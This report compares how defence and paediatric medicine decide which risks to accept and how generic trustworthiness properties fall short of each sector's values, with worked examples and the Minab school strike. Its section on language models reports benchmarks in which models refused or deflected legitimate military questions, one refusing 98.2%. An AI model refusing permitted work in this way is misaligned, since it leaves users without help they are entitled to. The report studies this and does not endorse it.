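Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, who may accept a risk depends on its level. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, a more senior programme executive can accept a serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. A representative of the military users must also agree to serious and high risks.

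The matrix is quick to use and stops junior staff from quietly accepting a deadly hazard, but its categories are coarse. The "catastrophic" column covers any mishap that could kill, whether one person or 150, as well as a financial loss of $10 million. The "remote" row covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. The result also depends on the unit engineers choose, because the standard lets them express probability per missile firing, per flight hour, per year or over the life of one item.

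The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The matrix shows how senior that authority must be, but it sets no limit above which the authority should refuse the risk.

The standard gives firmer advice on protective measures, ranking removal of the hazard by design first and warnings, procedures and training last. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill, so "operators know to watch for airliners" would be a poor safety argument for the air-defence system. Some of this advice may change, since slides published in 2024 by NDIA, an American defence industry association, list 62 gaps in the standard and mention a possible successor.

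### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and bystanders to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers shorten to ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the test, which comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may stop only when these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

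The test favours safety, so a measure can cost more than its benefit is worth and still be compulsory. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not. In most cases, inspectors compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. A new technology may have little established practice, so the employer has to weigh the cost against the risk from first principles.

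In air defence, a feed of civil flight data would almost certainly pass the ALARP test, because it costs little compared with the loss of an airliner full of people. In the oxygen controller, a second sensor would help detect when the first had come loose, but it might also injure a preterm baby's fragile skin. The ALARP test deals mainly with sacrifices by an employer, and is less helpful when the extra protection burdens the person it protects.

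A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be too high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024) therefore adds a separate test of whether the risk is tolerable, which includes whether wider society would accept it. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) also requires both tests, but blurs them by describing a risk as tolerable, under most circumstances, when reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. A team relying on that description could apply the ALARP test twice and never ask whether the remaining risk was too high.

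HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests numbers for the tolerability test, as guidelines and not rigid limits:

- A yearly risk of death of one in a million is low enough to be broadly acceptable.
- One in 1,000 a year is the most that workers should normally face.
- One in 10,000 a year is the most that members of the public should face when others impose the risk on them for the good of society.
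- An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should not be likelier than one in 5,000 a year.

HSE found no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an older person's, but the public seems to expect more care where children are involved. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license adventure centres, even though deaths at such centres had been rare.

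HSE also remarks that "what is tolerable may differ in peace or war", and the UK Ministry of Defence repeats the sentence in its own policy. The ministry's diagram of risk levels allows even risks in the "unacceptable" region in exceptional circumstances, namely actual or imminent combat or saving a life. A children's ward could claim the exception for saving a life as easily as an army could. The ministry does not specify in the diagram whether the life saved must be that of the person bearing the risk.

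### Benefit and risk in medical devices

ISO 14971, the medical device standard, sets no acceptable level of risk either. The manufacturer writes its own criteria, taking account of regulations, current medical practice and the concerns of those affected. It then reduces each risk. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and no further measure is practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. Finally, it weighs all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits.

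European device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Regulators have generally read this as leaving little room for arguments about cost. The maker of an oxygen controller would therefore find it harder than a British employer to justify omitting a safety feature because it was expensive, but could omit the second sensor if adding it would do the baby more harm than good.

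Weighing benefit against risk works less well when the people who benefit are not the people in danger.

### One failure rate, two answers

The numbers in this example are invented, except for HSE's limits. Suppose the oxygen controller causes the death of one in 10,000 babies it treats, and the air-defence system in automatic mode shoots down one in 10,000 airliners that pass the base. A hospital treats 100 babies a year with the controller. The base leaves automatic mode on all year, and 20 airliners pass it every day, each carrying 150 people.

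| | Oxygen controller | Air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 babies | 1 in 10,000 passing airliners |
| Exposure in a year | 100 babies | 7,300 airliners |
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.01 | About 110 |
| Matrix result for a single use | Catastrophic and remote: serious | Catastrophic and remote: serious |
| Matrix result for a year at one site | Catastrophic and occasional: high | Catastrophic and frequent: high |
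| Who gains | The baby, and the nurses | People on the base |

Both systems rate as a serious risk if engineers count single uses and as a high risk if they count a whole year, even though one is expected to kill about 11,000 times as many people a year as the other.

Suppose also that the controller prevents five deaths per 10,000 babies by correcting drops in oxygen that a busy nurse would have missed. It then lowers each baby's risk of death by four in 10,000. The controller may kill a baby who would have survived without it, but nobody can tell beforehand which baby that will be. Parents who understood these figures would have good reason to agree to its use, and a regulator would have good reason to approve it.

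Without that benefit, the same failure rate would be hard to defend, because babies would die and the only gain would be time saved for nurses. The trial described earlier was far too small to show whether real controllers prevent deaths at that rate.

The airline passengers gain nothing from the air-defence system. Someone who flies past the base once a year has a one in 10,000 chance of being shot down, which is exactly HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public. But the chance that the system will destroy at least one airliner during the year is about 52%, and HSE's limit for an accident on that scale is 0.02%. HSE wrote these limits for industry, and a government at war might accept more risk, but a commander could still hardly justify leaving automatic mode on beneath a busy air route. The commander could accept the same failure rate if the authorities closed the airspace to airliners.

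### Who signs for the risk

In British defence, the people who sign to accept a risk are called duty holders. Each is a named person who answers for the risk to life in a particular military activity and can normally stop it. The system dates from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been badly prepared and that responsibility for safety had become unclear.

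The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) sets out four levels of duty holder. Each duty holder must have training and direct access to the level above. A duty holder who can't make a risk both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must pass it up the chain. The heads of the military commands usually hold the second-highest level. If they and their superiors can't resolve the problem, it goes to the Secretary of State for Defence. The activity should stop in the meantime, unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it.

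The Royal Navy follows civil safety rules where it can. Spayne and colleagues explain that duty holders may approve departures from those rules "for military gain", and that the greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder must be. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks. In an emergency, they can also deliberately break a rule without asking, but they remain accountable for the decision. For example, a commanding officer under attack might keep a radar running past its maintenance deadline.

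Duty holders are responsible for outsiders as well as for their own people. DE&S (2024), which buys equipment for the British armed forces, appoints them wherever there is a credible risk to life, including the lives of the public. But nobody in the chain represents the passengers in a passing airliner. The UK Ministry of Defence says people should face a risk only where "a clearly defined benefit is expected", without saying who should benefit. The American user representative doesn't represent outsiders either, but the forces that will operate the weapon.

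Several people and organisations share the decision about a medical device. A regulator or an independent assessment body decides whether the manufacturer may sell it, and an ethics committee decides whether researchers may test it on patients. For health software, NHS standards require the manufacturer and the hospital each to have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who reviews and approves the safety case. A doctor then decides whether the device suits a particular baby, and the parents normally have to consent.

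Medicine also allows exceptions to its rules. For example, a regulator can let a hospital use an unapproved device on humanitarian grounds when a patient has no good alternative. But that patient's own need justifies the exception, whereas an exception made for military gain may endanger one person for the sake of another.

Hospitals could adopt the ministry's principle that duty holders should control enough money to reduce the risks they answer for. The NHS standards leave resources to senior management, so a clinical safety officer can identify a danger without being able to pay for the remedy. Armed forces could require someone to sign on behalf of the people at risk. For example, a civil aviation authority could agree in writing to the conditions for automatic mode and to any airspace closure.

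### Who should set the limit

Everyone in these chains applies a threshold or a judgement about what is tolerable, and someone has to set it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken over this task from democratic institutions. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their argument has five main premises:

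- Nobody can show that a system is safe enough until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable.
- That decision involves public values as well as science. In a democracy, experts estimate the risk and public institutions decide how much of it to accept.
- Public institutions have not set such thresholds for AI, so developers have substituted vaguer ideas of safety, such as "alignment" (making a model pursue the goals people intend) and tests of general capabilities.
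- Developers and their allies use these ideas, together with fear of an arms race with China, to justify putting AI into military systems that would not meet established standards.
- Military and civilian standards influence each other, so weaker standards in defence can spread to civilian systems.

The premise about democracy draws on Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, harm is worse when it is concentrated on one person, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On a societal scale, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, the authorities care mainly about the total harm. Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use both. Khlaaf and Myers West see the military emphasis in American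 AI policy as a move towards the autocratic approach.

The earlier calculation that the air-defence system should be at least 94% sure before firing used the societal scale. It counted deaths on the base and in the airliner equally, regardless of who had agreed to the danger. Starr himself thought consent mattered a great deal, estimating in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them, though later researchers disputed the figure.

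Engineers now use "societal risk" differently from Starr, to mean the chance of a single accident that kills many people. In the invented example, HSE's limit on such accidents protected the airliner far better than its limit on risk to individuals. Strong concern for this kind of societal risk is therefore not a sign of autocracy, and anyone using Starr's distinction has to say which meaning they intend.

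The history of nuclear and industrial safety supports the claim that public institutions can set numerical limits. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death per 10,000 people a year, and HSE later set the same limit for the public. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. The limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths came from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island in Essex. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the sites had made improvements. In these cases experts proposed the numbers publicly, and politicians could reject them.

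Khlaaf and Myers West also have good evidence that developers use established safety terms loosely. In traditional engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets an existing target. They object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case to set the target. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because they give no probability and do not define a catastrophe. By contrast, the strictest traditional grade for a protective function allows it to fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

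Once someone installs a general-purpose model in a weapon or a medical device, its use is known and a numerical limit on acceptable risk is needed. Before then, a developer can fairly defend general testing without such a limit, because the model has no single use to which one could apply.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weaker where it defends existing military standards. MIL-STD-882E lets whichever official has authority to accept a risk decide how much is acceptable, so the public has a say only through the politicians who oversee that official. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on an average alone, but if the alternative to an oxygen controller is a nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand, parents will reasonably want to know which is safer.

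There is little evidence that weak military standards spread to civilian life. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a 2018 talk about NATO's use of civil standards, but that concerns influence in the opposite direction, as does the British ministry's borrowing from HSE. Military methods have spread to civilian use. For example, failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part could fail, began in the American armed forces in the 1940s and is now common among medical device makers. But Khlaaf and Myers West give no example of a lower military threshold leading to a lower civilian one. The danger would be greater if both sectors used one methodology with default thresholds, so a shared methodology should leave them blank.

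### The cost of delay

The strongest reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that delay in defence also causes deaths. They discuss the supposed arms race with China mainly to reject it, but this reply applies to any base already under attack, whether or not there is a race.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an enemy fires ten missiles a month at a base, and each missile that gets through kills two people. The old air-defence system lets two through, and a new one would let through only one. Each month of further testing before the new system is used would then mean two more deaths, or 12 over six months. On a simple count of deaths, six months of testing would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 12 deaths, which is equivalent to an 8% chance of saving an airliner with 150 people on board. If the airspace is already closed, the testing may well lead to more deaths than it prevents.

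The UK Ministry of Defence already allows teams to count time and operational effects, as well as money, when they judge whether a safety measure is grossly disproportionate. A test that would be compulsory in peacetime could therefore be unreasonable in wartime if it caused a year's delay.

The reply depends on an actual threat, because a base that is not under attack loses little by waiting. It also assumes that the new system is better, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. Most of the people who die because of a delay are members of the armed forces, but haste may kill passengers who never accepted any part in the war.

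Hospitals face the same problem when sick children wait for a device that could help them. Both sectors can reduce the harm from waiting by starting early with the closely supervised use described in the previous section.

The harm caused by delay is a good reason to tolerate more risk in wartime, but it does not justify letting developers set the threshold, because they do not bear the risk and may profit from an early sale. Ministers can decide in advance how much extra risk a war would justify and who may be exposed to it, and then answer to Parliament for the decision.

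## What goes wrong when generic trustworthiness stands in for a sector's values

A minister or hospital manager who accepts a risk will probably not read the whole assurance case, but a summary that describes the system as reliable, robust and explainable. These are trustworthiness properties, which people ask of systems in every sector. A developer can prove that a system has them without showing that it serves what the sector cares about, such as the best interests of a child or the protection of civilians.

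### The standard lists

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness in their 2022 AI vocabulary as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 risk management framework. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published six for AI in health. The table matches their headings.

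| Quality | ISO/IEC | NIST | NATO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliability | Valid and reliable | Reliability | Responsiveness |
| Robust | Robustness, resilience, security | Secure and resilient | Part of reliability | No heading |
| Safe | Safety | Safe | Part of reliability | Well-being and safety |
| Fair | Bias and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Bias mitigation | Inclusiveness and equity |
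| Explainable | Explainability, transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Explainability and traceability | Transparency and explainability |
| Private | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | No heading | Part of autonomy |
| Overseen | Controllability | Part of safety | Governability | Part of autonomy |
| Accountable | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
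| In one list only | | | Lawfulness | Public interest, sustainability |

The four lists overlap heavily. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) describe the whole field as having converged on a recognisable vocabulary. But the last row holds the entries closest to a sector's own values. A committee that merged the lists by keeping only what they share would lose the public interest and lawfulness, which brings in distinction and proportionality.

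*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) compares several other lists and sorts their terms into eight categories. It defines a trustworthiness quality as a property that, in the view of a system's stakeholders, encourages people to rely on the system or adopt it. The stakeholders include users, operators, developers, regulators, unintended users and, to some extent, the environment. A passenger flying past the base and a pilot the air-defence system shoots at neither rely on the system nor adopt it, so a team could satisfy all these stakeholders and still leave out two of the groups in most danger.

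The definitions of individual words also leave much unspecified. NIST uses an ISO/IEC definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Someone still has to specify the requirement, the time and the conditions. Even engineers define robustness differently. ISO and IEC define it as a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances change, while Chance and colleagues also include how easily people can modify the system and adapt it to new environments. A simple oxygen controller that nobody ever changes could be very robust by the first definition and barely robust by the second.

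ISO and IEC say in a note to their definition of trustworthiness that which characteristics matter depends on the sector and the product. NIST warns that these characteristics can conflict and that people have to balance them for each use. The trouble comes from readers who use the term but ignore the note.

### Six words in two settings

The table gives one possible meaning of each word for the two example systems, with an invented time limit.

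| Word | Oxygen controller | Air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Corrects low oxygen at any hour, for weeks without a break | Works within seconds of an alarm after months of standing idle |
| Robust | Copes with kicking, loose sensors and pauses in breathing | Copes with jamming, decoys and an enemy who has studied it |
| Fair | Keeps the baby's true blood oxygen in range, whatever the baby's skin colour | Is equally unlikely to fire at any civilian aircraft, whoever owns it and however old its equipment |
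| Explainable | A nurse can see why the oxygen went up, and parents can get an account in plain words | The operator can see at a glance what evidence contradicts the classification, and investigators can reconstruct each shot |
| Private | Only people with a proper reason see the baby's records | Camera footage of people who live near the base stays protected |
| Overseen | A nurse can take over by hand within a minute | A commander sets limits beforehand, and an operator can stop the system |

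"99.9% reliable" is ambiguous because reliability needs a different unit for each system. The controller runs all the time, so its maker can count failures per hour, and a fault usually appears soon. A fault in an idle launcher can stay hidden until somebody needs it, so its developer has to count failures per attack and test the equipment regularly between attacks.

A hospital can test robustness by recording the disturbances that disrupt a baby's sensor and replaying them, but a weapons developer has no recordings of tricks that enemies haven't tried yet.

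Fairness is hard on the ward because pulse oximeters can read too high in people with darker skin. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues studied adult patients in Michigan whose oximeters showed 92–96% saturation. Blood samples showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Later research on preterm babies found a smaller difference in the same direction. A controller that responds identically to every reading of 90% treats all babies alike, but it may give some less oxygen than their doctors intended.

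In air defence, the usual measures of fairness don't make sense until someone has chosen which groups to compare. The system is supposed to treat friend and foe differently. But the law of war forbids discrimination among the people it protects, so a developer could compare error rates for airliners from different countries, or for airliners and old private planes without modern transponders.

Military and pediatric-care systems can both give explanations that are accurate but unhelpful. When a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet, "Classified as a missile because it is descending like one" would have been an accurate explanation, but the crew needed to know what evidence suggested it was not a missile. A nurse has more time than a Patriot crew and can ask for more detail.

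Privacy matters a great deal to a child's family but has little to do with most radar tracks. An air-defence team that finds a privacy heading in a general checklist may instead fill it with secrecy measures, which keep information from the enemy. Secrecy protects the armed force, but it can also keep the families of its victims from learning what happened.

Oversight of the air-defence system depends mostly on the commander's limits, so a reviewer should examine them at least as closely as the operator's stop button.

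### Borrowed measures

In a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning, Andrew Selbst and four colleagues used the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a technical solution built for one social setting will do no harm in another. Programmers value reusable code, and they make it reusable by removing details of the setting. Some of those details may be what made the solution fair. A bank, for instance, might compare how often its software wrongly turns down applicants from different groups. A hospital that borrows the bank's method might get a result that doesn't measure anything that harms babies.

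In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach suggested how to check such a number. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so people infer it from something they can measure, and the inference depends on assumptions that they should state and test. Yorke (2026) summarises the argument in *Beyond accuracy*, calling a measure reliable if it gives consistent results under similar conditions, and valid if it captures what its users want to know.

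Yorke's own experiment shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Their accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet they disagreed with one another on 24.3% of the questions. On another 191 questions, all eight chose the same label and the human coders chose a different one. An organisation that tested only for agreement between configurations would have counted those 191 answers as sound. The human coders may have been wrong about some of them, but the configurations' agreement doesn't establish that.

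Suppose a hospital checks whether its oxygen controller is fair by comparing how much of the time babies' oxygen readings stay in the target range, and finds 80% for both Black and white babies. It repeats the check every month and gets the same result, so the measure is reliable. But the readings come from an oximeter, which may be wrong for one of the groups, so the result could stay at 80% for both while Black babies spent more time short of oxygen. To check the measure's validity, the hospital would need to compare the readings with blood samples, perhaps ones doctors had already taken for other reasons.

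### Four kinds of failure

The hospital's check shows how a system can meet the property while violating the value. Supervision can fail in the same way, as it did in the Tornado case. To spot this, a reviewer can describe a specific way the system might hurt the people the value protects, and ask which test result would then look different. If none would, the evidence does not show whether the system protects them from that harm.

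A property can also conflict with a value, so that improving one damages the other. Drones that keep operating without a radio link are more robust against jamming, but nobody can call them off. A hospital that deletes ethnicity from its records protects its patients' privacy but can no longer check whether oximeter errors affect one ethnic group more than another. Chance and colleagues mention such conflicts as an unresolved problem, and Bosch and colleagues note that the literature usually expects a trustworthy system to have all the properties at once.

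Bosch and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one from defence surveillance and none from a hospital, about using generative AI in software. They concluded that the same arrangement can be healthy in one organisation and harmful in another, and that more of a property such as human oversight is not always better. Requiring a nurse to approve every change in a baby's oxygen would increase oversight of the controller but make it nearly useless. A sign of this problem is a design change that raised a property's score despite objections from a clinician, a parent or a military lawyer.

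Some values have no generic counterpart, so a team that works through a general checklist leaves them out without ever deciding to. None of the eight shared qualities in the first table covers proportionality, the protection of an enemy pilot who has bailed out, or a nine-year-old's say in wearing a glucose sensor. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent such harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A reviewer can detect the omission by starting from the values in the sector's hazard log and checking that the assurance case makes at least one claim about each. A reviewer who starts from the claims will miss it, because every claim that was made will be supported.

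Finally, a label earned in one sector can make a system look trustworthy in another. A tool that a regulator has approved for adults looks safer for children than the evidence supports, and Khlaaf and Myers West similarly complain that AI developers borrow the credibility of the term "safety case". Bosch and colleagues interviewed a designer of driver-assistance software who aims for one failure in 100 million hours. Such a figure would impress buyers for a neonatal ward, but a controller set to the wrong saturation range could meet it while harming patients every hour, because following the wrong setting doesn't count as a failure. The warning sign is a certificate or figure that comes with no operating context, or with one that covers different patients, enemies or purposes.

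### Language models from both sides

General-purpose language models are a good test of these ideas because soldiers and children both use them, and developers train them to be "safe" without knowing which of them will be asking. Training a model to decline dangerous requests usually makes it safer for the general public, but researchers in both sectors have reported that the resulting models don't suit their users, for opposite reasons.

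*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions outright. Models also deflected between 0% and 21.3% of the questions, giving softer responses that did not answer them.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, suggests that refusal is a much smaller problem. It includes questions about when the rules of engagement allow an attack and how to handle detainees, and no model refused more than 1.7% of all the questions. The few refusals tended to be on questions where a mistake would matter most. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, and every model answered incorrectly more often than it refused. The models tested were fairly small or old, and their makers have since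 released stronger ones.

The two results are compatible because the benchmarks use different questions and test different models. But a buyer who saw only one result would misjudge how often models refuse military requests. A low refusal rate is also a poor measure of what an army should want, which includes a model that is accurate about the law of war and refuses to help anyone break it.

Papers on child safety complain that models answer too readily. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes general safety benchmarks as "largely adult-facing", a criticism *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) had already made. *MinorBench* (2025) gives examples of what such tests miss. A child might ask about tying a rope to a dog's collar and being pulled along on a skateboard, or how many helium balloons to tie to themselves. From an adult, the balloon question is a physics puzzle, and it contains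 nothing that would trigger a filter for forbidden content. Models handled such questions badly.

*MinorBench* also tested the models with different background instructions. Telling the models in these instructions that the user was 12 years old greatly improved their safety scores. This suggests that a hospital or school could get much better behaviour from the same model by telling it about the setting. It did not solve the problem, though, and some models remained clearly worse than others.

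Those models are now old, but *CAREBench* (2026) tested the leading models of mid-2026 and still found significant gaps in every one. It covers children at risk and adults looking for ways to harm a child, and many of the failures began with requests that contained nothing explicitly prohibited. A response passes if it recognises the risk and then refuses, calms the situation or steers the conversation elsewhere. Refusal alone would be a bad measure here too, because a child who hints at abuse and gets only "I can't discuss that" has received no help.

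The same level of caution therefore can't suit both groups, and a high score on a general safety test is weak evidence that a model suits either. The model also needs to adjust to who is asking and what they may lawfully or safely do with the answer, and each sector has to specify those conditions.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

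American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. With its help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Unlike this report's air-defence example, Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes. The case still shows that a targeting system could have many general properties and contribute to a disaster anyway, although whether Maven did contribute is disputed.

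According to most accounts, the underlying mistake was that military planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed a school there. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the intelligence record did not reflect the change. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

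Accounts of the software's part in the strike differ. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, because reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, Bloomberg also blamed a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) report that Pentagon investigators named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one of several causes.

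Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. These statements can all be true, because software can recommend a target from an outdated record without malfunctioning, and a person can approve the target in good faith.

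As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike on the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated target data. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said in April that all of the more than 13,000 targets struck by then were legitimate. The United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike on the school was a war crime.

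Even if the press is right about the outdated record, Maven could still have been reliable, since the same record would lead to the same recommendation every time. It could have been robust and secure, because nobody needed to jam or deceive anything. Its recommendation could have been explainable, because it could be traced to the entry that listed a naval base. It need not have exposed anyone's private data, and a person could have approved the strike. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed their tasks as programmed, which is roughly what these properties amount to.

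The software could even have passed a test of accuracy, because engineers who scored its recommendations against the military's own target records would have marked the school as correct.

Two entries in the standard lists would have been harder to satisfy. NIST asks for systems to be valid as well as reliable, and a recommendation to attack a naval base that no longer exists is not valid for its purpose. NATO asks for lawfulness, which includes the duty to check targets. An engineer could turn that duty into a property such as "always, if the system recommends a site, then an analyst has compared it with a satellite image from the past month and with public maps". The Decoder reports that targeting experts have since proposed a similar check, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review.

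This reading could be wrong. Some officials have spoken of ignored warnings, and if the Pentagon finds that staff overrode a good warning from the software, better software properties would not have saved the school. Either way, Lewis's advice that armed forces check the effects of their strikes afterwards holds. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI can repeat those assumptions faster.

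### What the general properties are good for

Defenders of the general lists claim that the listed properties are necessary, that they give people in different fields a common language, and that they catch failures any sector would reject. They can fairly say that no sensible person offers the lists as a complete account of what a system should do.

The last claim is the strongest. An engineer who knew nothing about war or medicine could have found Patriot's clock error at Dhahran by leaving the computer on for a week. The same fault would be just as unacceptable in an oxygen controller or a railway signal. Crashes, corrupted data and unprotected passwords are faults of the same kind, and a shared checklist is an easy way to find them.

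General questions can also expose what a sector has overlooked in its own practice. Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported in 1990 that oximeter errors were more common in Black patients. Although medicine is committed to treating patients equally, the problem got little attention until 2020. An outsider asking the standard question "does it work equally well for every group?" might have raised it sooner. Armed forces, too, may find it convenient to let their own experts define the values their weapons must meet. A published general list gives critics a standard to hold them to.

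Chance and colleagues argue that agreed categories make discussion clearer, which is partly true. A hospital engineer and a weapons engineer who both file evidence under "robustness" can find each other's work and learn from the methods. But they can also wrongly believe they agree when the hospital engineer is thinking of loose sensors and the weapons engineer is thinking of decoys. Requiring each of them to describe an event that would count as a failure reduces this risk.

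It is less clear that the properties are necessary. Privacy barely applies to a radar track. Good evidence of benefit can sometimes make up for a weak explanation, as when doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Reliability comes closest to being necessary everywhere, but its value depends on whether the system does the right thing, since a weapon aimed at a school does more harm if it works than if it fails.

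## One system under both sets of values: machine triage in a military hospital that treats children

A military hospital that treats local children has to respect both sectors' values at once. Suppose it uses software to decide which casualties to treat first. After a bomb goes off in a market, a truck brings in wounded soldiers, wounded children and perhaps the bomber. The hospital can't apply military values to some patients and pediatric values to others, because they all need the same few surgeons.

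### Children in military hospitals

Armed forces set up field hospitals for soldiers, but these hospitals regularly treat children too. *Pediatric Surgical Care in a Dutch Military Hospital in Afghanistan* (Idenburg, van Dongen and colleagues, 2015) compares published reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The largest report covers American military facilities, which admitted 7,505 children between 2001 and 2011. Children made up 5.8% of all admissions, and 8.5% of the children died. According to *Effects of armed conflict on child health and development*, 79% of the children were admitted for injuries, and injured children were more likely to die than injured adults. The comparison also includes a report by Suren Arul and colleagues on the British hospital at Camp Bastion in Afghanistan, which admitted 82 children in the first four months of 2011, about 2.5% of whom died.

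Children need a large share of the surgery in military hospitals. *Global surgery for paediatric casualties in armed conflict* reports that they make up 6% of all patients but 16% of surgical patients. In the Dutch hospital, patients under 17 made up 15% of the total and had 26% of the operations. When the hospital opened in 2006, it lacked proper equipment for children, and its staff had no special training in treating them. The staff later created a children's ward, brought in liquid antibiotics and made room for relatives to stay.

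Staff often don't know a patient's age. Idenburg and colleagues mention reports in which up to 48% of patients had no recorded age. This is a problem for triage software because the right rule depends on age.

### How the rules change with age

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment. In the 1980s, a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a widely used rule for adults. In 1995 Lou Romig, a pediatric emergency doctor, adapted it for children aged about one to eight and called the result JumpSTART. Rescuers use both rules at the scene, and hospitals sort patients again when they arrive. Armed forces have their own versions, but START and JumpSTART clearly show what changes with age.

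| Check | START | JumpSTART |
|---|---|---|
| Can the patient walk? | If so, minor | If so, minor |
| Is the patient still not breathing after a rescuer opens the airway? | Dead or beyond help | If there is a pulse, give five rescue breaths; immediate if breathing restarts, otherwise dead or beyond help |
| How fast is the breathing? | Immediate if above 30 breaths a minute | Immediate if below 15 or above 45 |
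| Is blood reaching the limbs? | Immediate if there is no pulse at the wrist | Immediate if there is no pulse in a limb |
| Is the patient aware? | Immediate if unable to follow a simple command | Immediate if unresponsive, or if pain produces only an abnormal response |
| None of the above | Delayed | Delayed |

Suppose a four-year-old girl has a broken leg and can't walk. She is alert, has a good pulse and takes 36 breaths a minute. Under START she is an immediate case, because her breathing rate is above the limit of 30. Under JumpSTART she can wait, because small children normally breathe faster than adults and 36 is within its limits. A hospital that used START for everyone might treat her before a soldier who needed the surgeon more.

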